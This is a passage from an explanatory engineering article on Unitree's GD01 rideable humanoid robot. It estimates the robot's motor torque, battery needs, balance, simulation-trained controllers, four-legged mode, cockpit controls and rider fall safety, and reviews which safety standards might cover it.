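Motor torque doesn't keep pace with this growth. The magnetic force in a motor acts on the rotor's surface, so torque depends on the surface area times the radius. For a fixed design, it therefore grows only in proportion to the motor's volume. An enlarged G1 would have motors that produce about 1,030 N·m in a body that needs 2,100. If Unitree gave the motors the same share of the weight in a 500 kg machine, they would produce about 1,700 N·m of the 3,500 required. In both cases, the required torque is about twice what the motors could supply, matching the twofold increase in height.

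Hydraulics follow the same rule, because a piston's area grows with the square of the machine's length and its lever arm grows in proportion to that length, but they start with far more force to spare.

Bending stress in an enlarged limb also doubles, but this problem is much easier to solve for the frame, because titanium alloy is two to three times as strong as common structural aluminium. Even aluminium might be strong enough for steady loads. A bending load of 3,500 N·m on a round tube 10 cm across with walls 4 mm thick produces a stress of about 120 megapascals, less than half of what ordinary structural aluminium takes before it bends permanently. Hard landings and years of repeated steps are better reasons for using titanium.

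### Ways to close the gap

A higher gear ratio is the most direct way to reduce the torque the motor must produce. At 20:1, the upper end of Unitree's usual range, a joint that delivers 3,500 N·m needs a motor that produces about 180 N·m, more than the G1's strongest joint delivers after gearing. At 100:1, 40 N·m is enough, even with the greater friction of a strain-wave gear.

A motor's rotor resists being sped up, and at the joint this resistance grows with the square of the gear ratio. The same rotor resists 25 times as much behind a 100:1 gear as behind a 20:1 gear. With a higher ratio, the joint gives way less when the foot strikes the ground, and the gear teeth take more of the shock. This matters more in a 500 kg machine than in a 35 kg one.

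Slower movement makes part of the increase possible. A leg swings somewhat like a pendulum, and a pendulum 2.05 times as long takes 1.43 times as long to swing. If the GD01 moves its joints at this slower natural pace, Unitree can raise the gear ratio by 43% without the motors having to spin faster, and the shortfall drops from a factor of 2.05 to 1.43. Moving even more slowly would close the rest, but the robot could not then step quickly when it stumbles.

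Keeping the knees straighter helps even more. With the H2's proportions, the GD01's thigh and shin would each be about 0.78 m long. When the robot stands on one leg with the hip directly above the ankle, the bent knee sticks out in front of the line along which the weight acts, and the further out it is, the more torque it needs. To hold 500 kg, the knee needs about 1,900 N·m when bent by 60°, about 980 N·m at 30° and about 330 N·m at 10°. People save effort in the same way. Going from 60° to 30° would by itself nearly make up the factor of two, as long as the robot never has to crouch on one leg or climb a high step. Balancing on nearly straight legs is harder, though, because a straight leg can't get any longer to correct a mistake.

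Unitree could also change the shape of the motor. Increasing the diameter of a thin, ring-shaped motor adds torque faster than weight, because the magnets push at a greater radius. A linkage, a set of rods between the motor and the joint, can give the motor more leverage in positions where the load is greatest. It also lets the designer mount a heavy knee motor near the hip, so the leg has less weight to swing. Saving weight in the arms or lower legs reduces the load on every joint above.

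Reporters' descriptions don't show which of these Unitree chose. WIPO's *Unitree Robotics* credits the company with over 200 patents, but that total doesn't identify the mechanism in the GD01's knee. The factor of two is a reason to doubt that a GD01 could ever move with the agility of a G1, but given how much straighter legs and slower steps contribute, it doesn't cast doubt on whether electric motors can carry the machine at a walk.

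### Peak torque and heat

All of these torques are peaks, which a motor can deliver only briefly. How long it can keep working depends on how fast it gets rid of heat, which Unitree's early humanoids did poorly. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the original G1 could hold 2 kg with its arms stretched out for only a few seconds before it had to cool down. With bent arms, it could hold 2–3 kg for two or three minutes, but then needed about half an hour to recover, and probably a full hour before it could go back to real work.

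Larger motors are harder to cool. An enlarged motor working at the same intensity produces as much heat per kilogram as the small one but has half the surface per kilogram to lose it through. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most of the G1's body cools passively, with fans only at the main control board and hip and a heat-spreading plate at the knee. A robot carrying 500 kg for an hour would probably need fans or liquid cooling at its leg joints.

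Unitree has improved its motors since the first G1. It packs the copper more densely, which lowers the electrical resistance, and appears to have smoothed the magnetic pull, which reduces wasted current. The motors of the G1+, a version from September 2026, heat up 72% less, according to Тітаренко's *Unitree G1+*. If that means 72% less heat at equal torque, the new motor could deliver 1.9 times the torque for the same heat, which would cover almost all of the shortfall from scaling. But the GD01 came out four months before the G1+ and may have older motors.

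### Walking power and battery weight

Engineers compare the energy use of walking machines by their cost of transport: the power they consume, divided by their weight (in newtons) times their speed. Published values for electric robots vary widely. MIT's four-legged Cheetah reached about 0.5 while running, and estimates for Honda's ASIMO, an early humanoid, are around 3. The power for a 500 kg GD01 walking at 1 m/s, a slow human pace, is then

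cost of transport × 4,900 N × 1 m/s.

The battery weights below assume that each kilogram of battery, with its casing, supplies 150 watt-hours.

| Cost of transport | Power at 1 m/s | Energy per kilometre | Battery for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 kW | 0.7 kWh | 16 kg |
| 1 | 4.9 kW | 1.4 kWh | 33 kg |
| 3 | 15 kW | 4.1 kWh | 98 kg |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because engineers designed the Cheetah for efficiency and it was running. A slow walker spends more energy per metre on holding itself up. Based on the other two rows, an hour's walking would take a battery of 33 to 98 kg. A 425 kg machine could carry that, though 98 kg would be nearly a quarter of its weight. Even in the middle row, the robot would use about eight times as much energy per kilometre as an electric car.

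Short bursts need much more power. iFixit's *Unitree Go2* gives a peak of 3,000 W for Unitree's 15 kg robot dog, or 200 W per kilogram. A GD01 with the same ratio would peak at about 85 kW, as much as a small car's engine, though nothing it does in the May video seems to require that much.

### The "Superman" robot

In August 2026 Unitree presented "Superman", a humanoid that shows what the company's motors can do in short bursts. It has legs 0.85 m long, jumps 2 m from a standing start and runs at up to 12.66 m/s. According to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026), the jump beats the human record by about 30 cm. Unitree developed the robot in just over three months.

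TechNode's *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026) points out that the company has not disclosed a detailed test protocol and that the robot isn't in commercial production. It is also unclear what the 2 m figure refers to. A human record of about 1.7 m matches the record for jumping onto a platform, where athletes pull their legs up and their centre of mass rises much less than their feet. If the robot does the same, its centre of mass might rise 1.3 m.

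If the legs push through 0.4 m before the feet leave the ground, raising the robot's centre of mass by 1.3 m takes an average force of about four times its weight and roughly 100 W per kilogram. Raising it by the full 2 m takes six times its weight and over 180 W per kilogram. By comparison, the middle estimate for the GD01's walking power is about 10 W per kilogram.

*宇树造出“超人”* (第一财经, 2026) quotes an industry source who said the motors' explosive power was important to the jump, along with the algorithm that steadies the landing and a battery that must not overheat. The jump is therefore good evidence that Unitree can build motors that are very powerful for their weight. If the company enlarged the jumping robot until its legs were as long as the GD01's, about 1.55 m, the push would fall to between 2.3 and 3.3 times the robot's weight, which is still more than walking requires.

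But the push lasts less than a fifth of a second, too short for the coils to heat up much, and afterwards the motors can rest. The GD01's motors have to carry the load at every step. If they could sustain a third of their burst torque, both legs together could push with a force of about one body weight from the same crouch, and in walking a single leg has to support the whole machine. The GD01 would therefore have to walk with its knees much straighter than a jumper's. "Superman" also doesn't have to carry a passenger or a cage, so its designers could use all the weight they saved to make it jump higher.

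## Balance, walking and the change from two legs to four

On two legs the GD01 is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while its controller, the software that commands its motors, keeps correcting its posture. Unitree has not published the controller, but the physics of falling and the controllers of smaller robots give a fair idea of what it has to do.

### How a two-legged robot stays up

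The controller repeats a four-step loop that starts with measurement. An inertial sensor in the torso, similar to the one in a phone, measures how fast the body is turning and which way gravity pulls. A sensor in each joint measures that joint's angle.

Next, the software estimates the position and speed of the centre of mass, since no sensor measures either directly. If one foot is flat on the ground and doesn't slip, the joint angles give the position of the rest of the body relative to that foot, and changes in the angles give its speed. If the centre of mass is 1.5 m above the ground, a one-degree error in the tilt puts its estimated position off by 2.6 cm.

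The third step is to calculate joint commands. The ankles can correct a small disturbance. When the robot presses down with its toes, the ground pushes back farther forward on the soles, which slows a forward tip. Pressing with the heels slows a backward tip. Swinging the arms or bending at the waist adds a little more correction.

Recovering from a larger disturbance requires a fourth step, moving a foot, which walking also requires constantly. The loop then starts again with the foot in its new position.

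### The pendulum and the robot's height

Engineers often simplify a walking robot to an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at the ground. An ordinary pendulum swings back to the middle, while an inverted one accelerates away from it. For small leans, the horizontal acceleration is

acceleration = (g ÷ h) × x,

where g is 9.8 m/s², h is the height of the centre of mass and x is its horizontal distance from the pivot. The further the weight has moved, the faster it accelerates, so the fall grows exponentially. Its pace depends on the time constant,

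T = √(h ÷ g).

Once a robot starts to fall, its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each time constant T. T is 0.27 s for a robot the size of the G1, with its centre of mass at about 0.7 m, and 0.39 s for the GD01, with its centre of mass at 1.5 m. Both heights are assumptions, slightly more than halfway up the robot, but T changes little with them because it depends on the square root of the height. For the GD01, heights of 1.3 m and 1.7 m would give 0.36 s and 0.42 s.

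Starting at rest with a lean of 1°, the smaller G1 reaches 10° after about 0.8 s and the GD01 after about 1.2 s. Taller objects tip more slowly, which is also why a broomstick is easier to balance on the palm than a pencil. Many walking controllers issue new commands about 50 times a second, which would allow the GD01 about 20 corrections per time constant and the G1 about 13.

The time constant T also helps determine where the next foot should go. If the centre of mass moves at speed v, a foot that lands v × T ahead of it brings the body to rest directly above that foot. At 1 m/s, that is 0.27 m ahead for the G1 and 0.39 m for the GD01. The GD01's legs are about twice as long as the G1's, so it can easily step that far.

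Getting the foot there in time is harder. A leg's resistance to swinging grows with its weight and the square of its length. If the legs make up the same share of both robots' weight, the GD01's leg has

(500 ÷ 35) × 2.05² ≈ 60

times the resistance of the G1's. The slower fall allows nearly one and a half times as long for the step, which cuts the torque needed to about 28 times the G1's. So being tall makes balance easier for the software and harder for the motors.

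A standing robot can absorb some shoves without stepping, as long as the spot v × T away from its centre of mass is still inside its support area. If the GD01's heels are 0.2 m behind its centre of mass, a sudden shove can set it moving backwards at up to

0.2 m ÷ 0.39 s ≈ 0.51 m/s.

For 500 kg that is about 256 N·s, more than four times the momentum assumed for the fist in the wall scene. The GD01 could absorb the recoil of such a punch just by shifting the pressure under its feet. A 35 kg G1 with heels 0.1 m behind its centre of mass could absorb only about 13 N·s this way. A firm shove of 50 N·s from a person would force the G1 to step back, but the GD01 would stay in place. The absorption figures are upper limits because they assume that the ankles are strong enough and react at once.

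The occupant affects balance less than the 500 kg figure suggests. A 75 kg person adds about 18% to the weight of the empty machine, like a G1 carrying a 6 kg backpack. If the person's centre of mass is at 1.8 m, the whole robot's centre of mass rises by about 5 cm. Leaning forward by 10 cm shifts the robot's centre of mass by only 1.5 cm.

One of the stronger endorsements of the GD01 greatly overstates the load it carries. In Xinhua's *中国企业发布载人变形机甲吸引广泛关注* (2026), Zhou Guohui, who heads a science-popularisation federation in Zhejiang, praises the robot for walking stably under a load of about 500 kg, which would be more than its own weight. But the 500 kg includes the robot itself.

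### Controllers trained in simulation

For decades, engineers wrote walking controllers largely by hand, often using a pendulum model to plan each step. Many now use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements in a simulator, scores them, and adjusts the controller to raise the score. Unitree publishes code for training several of its smaller robots this way, so it probably used the same method for at least part of the GD01's controller.

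MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Complex Terrain Locomotion*, a guide to training a simulated version of a small Unitree robot dog, describes a controller that is a neural network, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. For rough ground, the controller takes in 48 values and outputs a target position for each of the 12 joints in the robot's four legs. Controllers of this type usually divide the 48 inputs as follows.

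| Input | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Speed of the body in three directions | 3 |
| Rate of turning about three axes | 3 |
| Direction of gravity relative to the body | 3 |
| Commanded speed forwards, sideways and in turning | 3 |
| Joint angles | 12 |
| Joint speeds | 12 |
| Previous joint commands | 12 |

Each motor then pulls its joint towards the target position, much as a spring would. The controller in this layout gets no information about the ground ahead, so it can react to a stone only after a foot touches it. For stairs, engineers often add a map of ground heights from cameras or laser sensors.

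The training goals that MotrixLab lists are to follow the commanded speed, keep the body steady, use little energy and cope with different ground. A common formula for the speed score is

score = exp(−error² ÷ 0.25),

with the error in metres per second. A robot that should walk at 1 m/s scores 0.85 at 0.8 m/s and 0.37 at 0.5 m/s. A fall ends the attempt and so forfeits all further points. After each batch of attempts, the training program changes the network slightly to make the higher-scoring movements more likely.

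This takes a great deal of practice, which a simulator can provide quickly. With 4,000 copies of the robot walking at once, even a simulator running in real time would produce more than five months of experience in an hour. A simulated half-ton robot can also fall thousands of times without damage, while a real prototype might break on its first fall. The GD01 would need a larger network than a robot dog, but this adds little difficulty. If it had 23 joints, like the simplest G1, the same layout would give 81 inputs and 23 outputs.

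The driver supplies the three commanded speeds. These could come from a joystick in the cockpit or a handset outside, and the controller would balance the robot in the same way, so the steady walking in the May video can't be used to tell who was steering. Fast Company writes that an integrated AI system coordinates the limbs and handles spatial awareness so that the pilot doesn't have to, but it gives no source. A controller like the one above would explain the coordination, but not any awareness of the surroundings.

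### From the simulator to a half-ton machine

A network that controls walking well in simulation can let the real robot fall over, because real gears rub, motors respond late and floors are slippery. Engineers prepare for this by randomly varying the simulation, for example by reducing the floor's grip, making the torso heavier or shoving the robot from the side. A controller that works across thousands of such variations is more likely to work on the real machine. Engineers then usually test it with the robot on a safety line, measure where the robot's movements differ from the simulation, and train the controller again.

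For the GD01, the variations would have to include the occupant, who could weigh up to 100 kg and raise the total weight from about 425 kg to 525 kg. The May video shows the robot moving both with and without a figure on board, so its controller, or pair of controllers, can handle some change in load, though perhaps not an adult's weight.

Much of this work is redone for each new robot. In *PTRL*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) identify two main obstacles: training each robot separately takes a lot of computing, and a controller trained on one robot performs poorly on another. Their method transfers a trained network to another robot and retrains only some of its layers, keeping the rest frozen.

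Unitree could in principle adapt the controller of its 1.82 m H2 humanoid for the GD01. The layers that coordinate the legs might carry over reasonably well. But the GD01 weighs seven times as much, and by the pendulum formula its steps should take about a fifth longer, so retraining would have to change both the force and the timing of the movements.

### Tipping back onto four limbs

To change to four-legged mode, the GD01 tips its torso back and puts its fists on the ground, using its arms as a second pair of legs. The position is like that of a person who bends backwards into a crab walk, with the chest facing up, more than that of the giant robot dog to which Bild, a writer for the technology site Hackster.io, compares it. Because the seat doesn't turn with the torso, the rider lies facing the sky and travels head first, according to Mikeshouts' *Unitree GD01 Manned Transforming Mech*.

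The difficult part comes before the fists touch down. Suppose that the torso, arms and occupant make up 60% of the weight, with their shared centre of mass 0.6 m above the hips. When the torso is horizontal, that part of the body has moved back by 0.6 m and the centre of mass of the whole robot by

0.6 × 0.6 m = 0.36 m.

When the robot stands upright, its heels are only 0.2 m behind its centre of mass, so it would fall backwards unless something compensated. Bending its knees and pushing its hips about 0.2 m forward, much as a limbo dancer does, keeps its weight just above the heels. Bending the knees also lowers the hips and brings the fists closer to the ground.

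The alternative, letting the robot fall and catching it with the arms, is unlikely to be the normal method because the change takes too long. According to the company description in 吴 and 张, it takes several seconds. By the pendulum formula, a GD01 leaning back at 5° would reach 45° in just over one second. The descent must therefore be controlled, at least until the fists are close to the ground.

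The same calculation casts doubt on Notebookcheck's suggestion that the robot drops onto four limbs whenever it is about to lose its balance. It would have about a second to detect the fall, swing both arms behind it and brace them, and doing so would help only in a backward fall.

Getting up again requires more strength. Raising the centre of mass from 0.9 m to 1.5 m takes about 2.9 kilojoules, or roughly 1 kW over three seconds, which is well within the power estimated for walking. The start is the hardest part, because the upper body is horizontal and its weight acts on the longest lever arm. The arms can help by pushing off the ground until they lose contact.

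东方财富网 reports that staff at the September trade fair partly credited a "transformation control algorithm" for the robot's stability as it changes mode. The term could refer to a learned controller, a fixed sequence of postures or a mixture of the two. A fixed sequence might be enough on a level floor with a known load, but on a slope or with a heavier occupant, the controller would have to adjust the sequence as it went.

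### How much steadier four limbs are

The table uses assumed dimensions to estimate how much the larger support area and lower centre of mass improve stability in four-legged mode. On two legs, each sole is 0.4 m long and 0.2 m wide, and the outer edges of the feet are 0.6 m apart. On all fours, the limbs stand at the corners of a rectangle 1.6 m long and 0.7 m wide. The last two columns show how far a rigid robot could tilt before its centre of mass passed the edge of the support area.

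| Posture | Support area | Height of centre of mass | Tilt forwards or backwards | Tilt sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one foot | 0.08 m² | 1.5 m | 8° | 4° |
| On two feet | 0.24 m² | 1.5 m | 8° | 11° |
| On four limbs | 1.1 m² | 0.9 m | 42° | 21° |

With all four limbs on the ground, the robot has more than four times the support area it has on two feet, and it would stay up without active balance control as long as its joints held. The advantage shrinks when it walks because it has to lift a limb.

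With one limb in the air, the support area is a triangle, and a centre of mass in the middle of the rectangle lies exactly on the triangle's edge. The robot therefore has to shift its body away from a limb before lifting it. A sideways shift of 10 cm leaves a margin of about 6°, only slightly more than it has on one foot in two-legged mode. But a robot moving one limb at a time can stop at any point, because the other three are always on the ground.

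A trotting robot dog lifts two diagonally opposite legs together. If the GD01 trotted, its support area would shrink to a narrow strip and it would depend on active balance again. Its lower centre of mass would then be a disadvantage, because the time constant for tipping from a height of 0.9 m is only 0.30 s.

Reporters don't agree on how the GD01 moves on all fours. Bild of Hackster.io calls it a crawl, while the Live Science headline uses the word "bounding". A literal bound is a gallop-like gait in which the front and back legs push off in pairs, and it would demand far more of the motors than a crawl. Nothing else in the coverage suggests that the half-ton robot left the ground, so "bounding" is probably a lively word for walking.

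### Stairs, slopes and rubble

According to 吴 and 张, Unitree says that the GD01's two-legged mode suits flat city surfaces, where the robot can walk and turn smoothly, and that its four-legged mode can handle stairs, slopes, mountains and ruins. This division makes sense given the support areas above. Shots of the robot walking upright on a street can't confirm the claims about difficult ground, because those claims concern the four-legged mode.

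heise online, which saw only flat ground in the May video, expected Unitree to adapt the robot to harder terrain later. Cheng's "mixed terrain" remains the one published description that points the other way.

No film of the GD01 on stairs, a hillside or rubble seems to have appeared since. In August, TechNode still wrote that two ways of walking could "potentially" make the machine more flexible on complex ground. A month later, Wang called it an off-road vehicle. Three days before the September trade fair opened, 每日商报's *机甲亮真身、打卡“火星表面”* (2026) reported that the robot was standing quietly in the exhibition hall.

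Unitree does have material of this kind for smaller machines. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in August, covers the company's AS2-W, a robot with four wheeled legs, meant for rough ground. If the GD01 climbed well, Unitree would probably film it climbing too. The company may only be worried about damaging an expensive prototype on a rock slope, but a buyer would have the same worry.

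An informal test in September showed that how well a robot walks on flat ground is a poor guide to how well it climbs. A Chinese video team raced five robot dogs from different makers, first along a paved course and then up a steep slope of loose gravel, according to 快科技's *5条国产机器狗冲击好汉坡* (2026). Unitree's Go2 Pro won both races, in 28.27 seconds on the flat and 3 minutes 0.56 seconds on the slope. The Lite3, from the Chinese company Deep Robotics, came third on the flat but last on the slope. Vbot's BoBo, which was slower than the Lite3 on the flat, came third on the slope.

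On loose stones the feet slip at every step, so the controller has to keep correcting the robot's posture. The result comes from a single test, and 快科技 warns that damp soil or a different scatter of stones could have changed it. This hardly weakens the comparison with the GD01, for which no slope test results are available.

Stairs are no longer unusual for legged robots. In November, Thompson (2026) reported in *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first* that nearly 90 robots, some four-legged and some humanoid, attempted the roughly 3,100 uneven stone steps of Mount Tai in a climbing event in eastern China. An expert quoted in Yicai's report on the "Superman" robot says that walking on stairs and complex ground relies on control methods developed for fast running. Unitree therefore has much of the software knowledge it needs, but the GD01's size brings problems that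 a robot dog doesn't have.

If the GD01's soles are scaled up from the G1's in proportion to its height, they put about 3.4 times as much pressure on the ground, because the robot has about 14 times the weight on about four times the sole area. The fists probably press harder still. If each touches the ground with a patch 15 cm square, then in a trot, with half the weight on one fist, the pressure under it is nearly twice that under a sole when the robot stands on one foot. On soft soil the arms would sink first, and in rubble they could push loose blocks aside.

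A stair 17 cm high is low for a robot with legs about 1.5 m long, but a tread 28 cm deep would support only 70% of a 40 cm sole. In four-legged mode, the slope of the staircase matters more. Stairs of these dimensions rise at about 31°, and the example robot tips over lengthwise at 42°. With its body parallel to the stairs, it would have a margin of about 11° when all four limbs were down, and less whenever it lifted one. Bending the uphill limbs would bring the body closer to level and widen the margin, but only if the controller could measure the slope and the bent arms could carry their share of the weight.

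## The cockpit, falls and the law

The GD01's rider sits in an open metal cage with their head about 2.2 m above the ground. The machine falls over if its software or power fails. Unitree didn't explain in its announcement how the rider steers or what protects them in a fall, and most of the safety standards closest to covering such a machine exclude robots that carry people.

### Getting in and out

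The seat is probably about 1.6 m up, just above the robot's hips and roughly as high as a horse's back. The GD01 has nothing like a stirrup, so Wang had to climb its leg in the May video. According to heise online, Unitree installed the seat and belts for the demonstration, so it is unclear what a buyer would get. Stuff wrote that the cockpit looked fairly cramped.

The robot has to balance while somebody climbs on. If the weight of a 75 kg climber acts 0.4 m in front of the robot's own, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

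(75 ÷ 500) × 0.4 m = 0.06 m,

less than a third of the distance to the toes if that is 0.2 m. The robot is therefore unlikely to tip over. A sudden corrective movement is a bigger danger, because a climber with one foot on the robot's knee and a hand on its hip has both close to joints that could crush them. If the robot knelt and locked its joints first, it would avoid this and bring the seat lower as well.

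Getting out after a fall could be harder. If the robot lands on its back, the rider is face up in the seat and can undo the belts, but if it lands on its front, the open side of the cage faces the ground. Helpers would then have to raise one end of the machine, which means lifting about half its weight, or 50 kg each for five people.

### Joystick or remote control

It is still unclear whether the GD01's cockpit has working controls. In May, 吴 and 张 reported a joystick, but heise online reported no controls in the machine Unitree filmed.

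Later coverage doesn't settle the matter. In July, China Daily's *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (2026) still called the GD01 a "rideable humanoid mech prototype". In August, TechNode wrote that a person operates it from the cockpit, but began the passage with "reportedly" and named nobody who had done so. 东方财富网's report on the September trade fair mentions the half-open cockpit but no controls.

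A photograph of a joystick wouldn't show that Unitree had connected it safely to a machine with a person inside. Joysticks are cheap, and Unitree could fit one in an afternoon, but connecting it safely takes much longer.

### What the driver decides and what the computer decides

No driver could balance the GD01 by hand. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something unexpected. By the pendulum formula, a lean that is already growing nearly doubles in that time. The driver would also have to coordinate perhaps 20 or more joints, so the driver has to choose the direction, speed and action and leave the footsteps and balance to the computer.

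*Basic Motion Command*, part of a Rainbow Robotics manual, describes the controls for another legged robot. The left stick moves the robot forwards, backwards and sideways, and the right stick turns it. In one mode, a controller trained by reinforcement learning uses the onboard camera to adapt the robot's steps to the ground. The operator can also limit the top speed and adjust how high the robot carries its body and lifts its feet. The GD01 could use the same layout, with extra buttons for punching and switching to four legs.

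Operators of remote-controlled humanoids already share the work in this way. *扔掉遥控器* (谢, 2026) describes a half-marathon for robots in which operators steered their machines around bends and potholes, while 40% of the robots navigated on their own.

An operator outside can watch the robot's feet, but a driver in the seat probably can't. If the driver's eyes are 2.1 m above the ground, and the knees are 0.5 m in front of the eyes and 0.6 m below them, the knees hide the ground ahead for

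2.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 1.75 m.

At 1 m/s, the next foot may land only 0.4 m ahead, well inside the area the driver can't see. On rough ground, either the software must choose footholds using its own sensors, or the driver needs a camera view of the feet.

Riding also creates a problem that a handset avoids, because every step shakes the driver's arm and with it the joystick. A lurch forward can throw the hand back, which slows the robot and throws the hand forward again. Aircraft and heavy vehicles have the same problem, and engineers usually deal with it by adding an armrest, stiffening the stick and programming the software to ignore very rapid movements.

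The computer must also be able to delay or refuse a command. If the driver asks for a punch in the middle of a step, the robot should put its foot down before punching. It should refuse to tip back onto four limbs if somebody is standing behind it, but it can only do so if its sensors can detect that person.

### How hard the rider's head would hit the ground

The simplest model of a fall treats the robot as a rigid, uniform rod 2.7 m long that pivots at its feet. As it topples, the height it loses turns into rotation:

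m × g × L ÷ 2 = ½ × (m × L² ÷ 3) × ω².

Here m is the mass, g is 9.8 m/s², L is the length and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. The mass cancels out, which leaves

ω = √(3g ÷ L) = √(3 × 9.8 ÷ 2.7) ≈ 3.3 radians per second.

A head 2.2 m from the feet then reaches the ground at

2.2 m × 3.3 per second ≈ 7.3 m/s,

or 26 km/h. That is as fast as if it had dropped freely from 2.7 m, although it started half a metre lower. The lower part of the rod hardly moves, so much of the energy it loses ends up in the upper part, where the rider sits.

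The result doesn't depend much on how the weight is distributed. With the centre of mass at 1.5 m and the weight spread around it as widely as in the rod, the speed is 7.1 m/s. A fall from a 5° lean takes about one and a half seconds.

How badly the fall injures the rider depends largely on how far the head travels while it stops. The average deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the stopping distance, which comes to about 130 times normal gravity over 2 cm, 27 times over 10 cm and 9 times over 30 cm. European test rules for motorcycle helmets include an impact at 7.5 m/s, while those for bicycle helmets use about 5.4 m/s. A motorcycle or racing helmet, like the one on the figure in the May video, is therefore the right kind for this fall.

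Bystanders are also at risk. The top of the rod hits the ground at 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) and can land 2.7 m from the feet in any direction. Spectators would need to stay more than 2.7 m away, because the robot may stumble a step or two or throw out an arm before it falls.

### What the cage and belts can do

A cage protects the rider only if it keeps its shape. The falling rod releases about 6.6 kilojoules. If the cage hits the ground at about head height, crumples by 10 cm and absorbs all of this energy, the average force on it is

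6,600 J ÷ 0.1 m = 66,000 N,

or 66 kN, roughly the weight of 6.7 tonnes. A tube of ordinary structural steel, 40 mm across with 2 mm walls and firmly fixed at both ends of a 0.8 m span, begins to bend permanently under about 5 kN at its middle. Many such tubes would have to share the load, or another part of the robot would have to land first. In a sideways fall, the shoulder and arm might do so. The bicycle-tyre padding on the GD01's tubes is far too thin to cushion this impact.

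Belts hold the rider inside the space the cage protects. Without them, the rider could hit the tubes at 7 m/s, or be thrown out and end up under the machine. Belts also stretch a little, which lengthens the rider's stopping distance. They don't hold the arms, though, and a rider who instinctively reaches out could trap a hand between a tube and the ground. Some racing cars have window nets to keep the driver's arms inside.

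In a backward fall, the seat spreads the force across the rider's whole back, as long as there is a solid headrest. In a forward fall, the straps take the load and the rider's head whips forward.

### Falling from a lower height

The controller can reduce the impact by lowering the robot before it hits the ground. The table compares the full fall with three gentler ones. The gentler cases don't include any braking by the motors at the end.

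| Type of fall | Speed of the rider's head | Equivalent free drop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid fall from full height | 7.3 m/s (26 km/h) | 2.7 m |
| Rigid fall after crouching by 1 m | 5.0 m/s (18 km/h) | 1.3 m |
| Legs fold and the body drops straight down by 1 m | 4.4 m/s (16 km/h) | 1.0 m |
| Limbs fold in four-legged mode and the body drops by 0.6 m | 3.4 m/s (12 km/h) | 0.6 m |

Crouching by a metre cuts the energy of the head's impact by more than half. The crouch takes about 0.9 seconds if the robot accelerates downwards at half the rate of free fall and then brakes equally hard. A robot that reacts early in the fall has enough time, but to brake, its legs have to push with 1.5 times its weight while the knees are deeply bent. If the legs aren't strong enough, the robot lands harder, but still from a lower height.

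If the robot falls backwards and gets its arms into place in time, they could bend under the load and slow the torso over 30 cm or more. A robot with arms would more naturally fall forwards onto its fists, as people put out their hands, but its elbows and shoulders would have to withstand the shock. Engineers are working on such methods. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, identifies control that copes with falls and hardware failures as a recent research trend.

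### Why cutting the power is dangerous

If an emergency stop immediately cuts the power to a GD01 on two legs, the robot may fall on its rider, whereas a lathe or conveyor belt would come to rest where it is.

Without brakes, the joints then fold under the robot's weight, slowed only by friction in the gears and any electrical damping in the motors. Brakes that lock when the current stops would keep the robot standing if its centre of mass were above its feet and it was barely moving. If they locked in the middle of a step, the robot would fall almost like the rigid rod, which is the worst case in the table.

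International machinery standards allow the emergency button to start a controlled stop instead, with the power going off only once the machine has come to rest. On the GD01, the button should make the robot put both feet down, crouch or kneel, and then switch off. This would also protect a rider who presses the button in fright.

The disadvantage is a delay of perhaps two or three seconds, which is too long for someone whose hand is caught in the robot's elbow. A separate command could stop the arms immediately while the legs keep working. An immediate power cut would still be useful once the robot is on the ground, for instance if a limb keeps moving.

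A controlled stop also needs backup power in case the main battery fails. Supplying 5 kW for three seconds takes 15 kilojoules, or about 4 watt-hours. Delivering that energy so quickly is harder than storing it, but a battery that can supply 1.5 kW per kilogram would weigh little more than 3 kg. Leaving it out of a machine of about 425 kg would be hard to justify. A backup battery doesn't help if the computer or a knee motor fails, so the cage and belts remain necessary.

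### Safety standards that nearly fit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, is writing a standard for dynamically stable robots. ISO had found that its standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots and that its standard for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That suggests publication around mid-2028.

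ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* deals with the GD01's main hazard but doesn't cover the GD01 itself. Its scope excludes robots "intended to be ridden by humans", road vehicles and robots outside industrial workplaces. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under the control of a driver or operator, so an empty GD01 controlled by handset would probably be excluded too.

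The closest standard is an older one, ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers "person carrier" robots that travel at up to 20 km/h. It's debatable whether the GD01 counts as a personal care robot, but some of the requirements would suit it. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* gives two examples: a person carrier should check that its passenger is correctly seated before it moves, and should stop where the passenger can get off safely. The second would be demanding for the GD01, whose seat is 1.6 m up.

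Even this partial fit may soon disappear, because ISO is preparing a new edition of the standard. The 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), removes the clauses on person carriers and explicitly sets no requirements for transporting people or taking part in road traffic. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* shows a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. Unless that text restores the missing clauses, the standard will suit a GD01 carrying goods better than one carrying a person.

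Construction machinery has long-established rules for protecting people who ride on machines that can overturn. ISO's main standard for roll-over frames covers earth-moving machines, such as loaders and bulldozers, weighing at least 700 kg. In a laboratory, testers press on the frame from several directions, and it must not bend into the space a seated operator occupies. The downward load is about twice the machine's weight, or about 10 kN for a 500 kg machine. A falling GD01 could put several times that force on its cage, so passing this part of the test wouldn't show that the rider would be safe.

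The EU's Machinery Directive sets a broader requirement. A self-propelled machine with a ride-on driver must have a protective structure if it can roll or tip over, unless the structure would increase the risk. A GD01 sold in the EU would probably have to meet this requirement even without a standard written for it.

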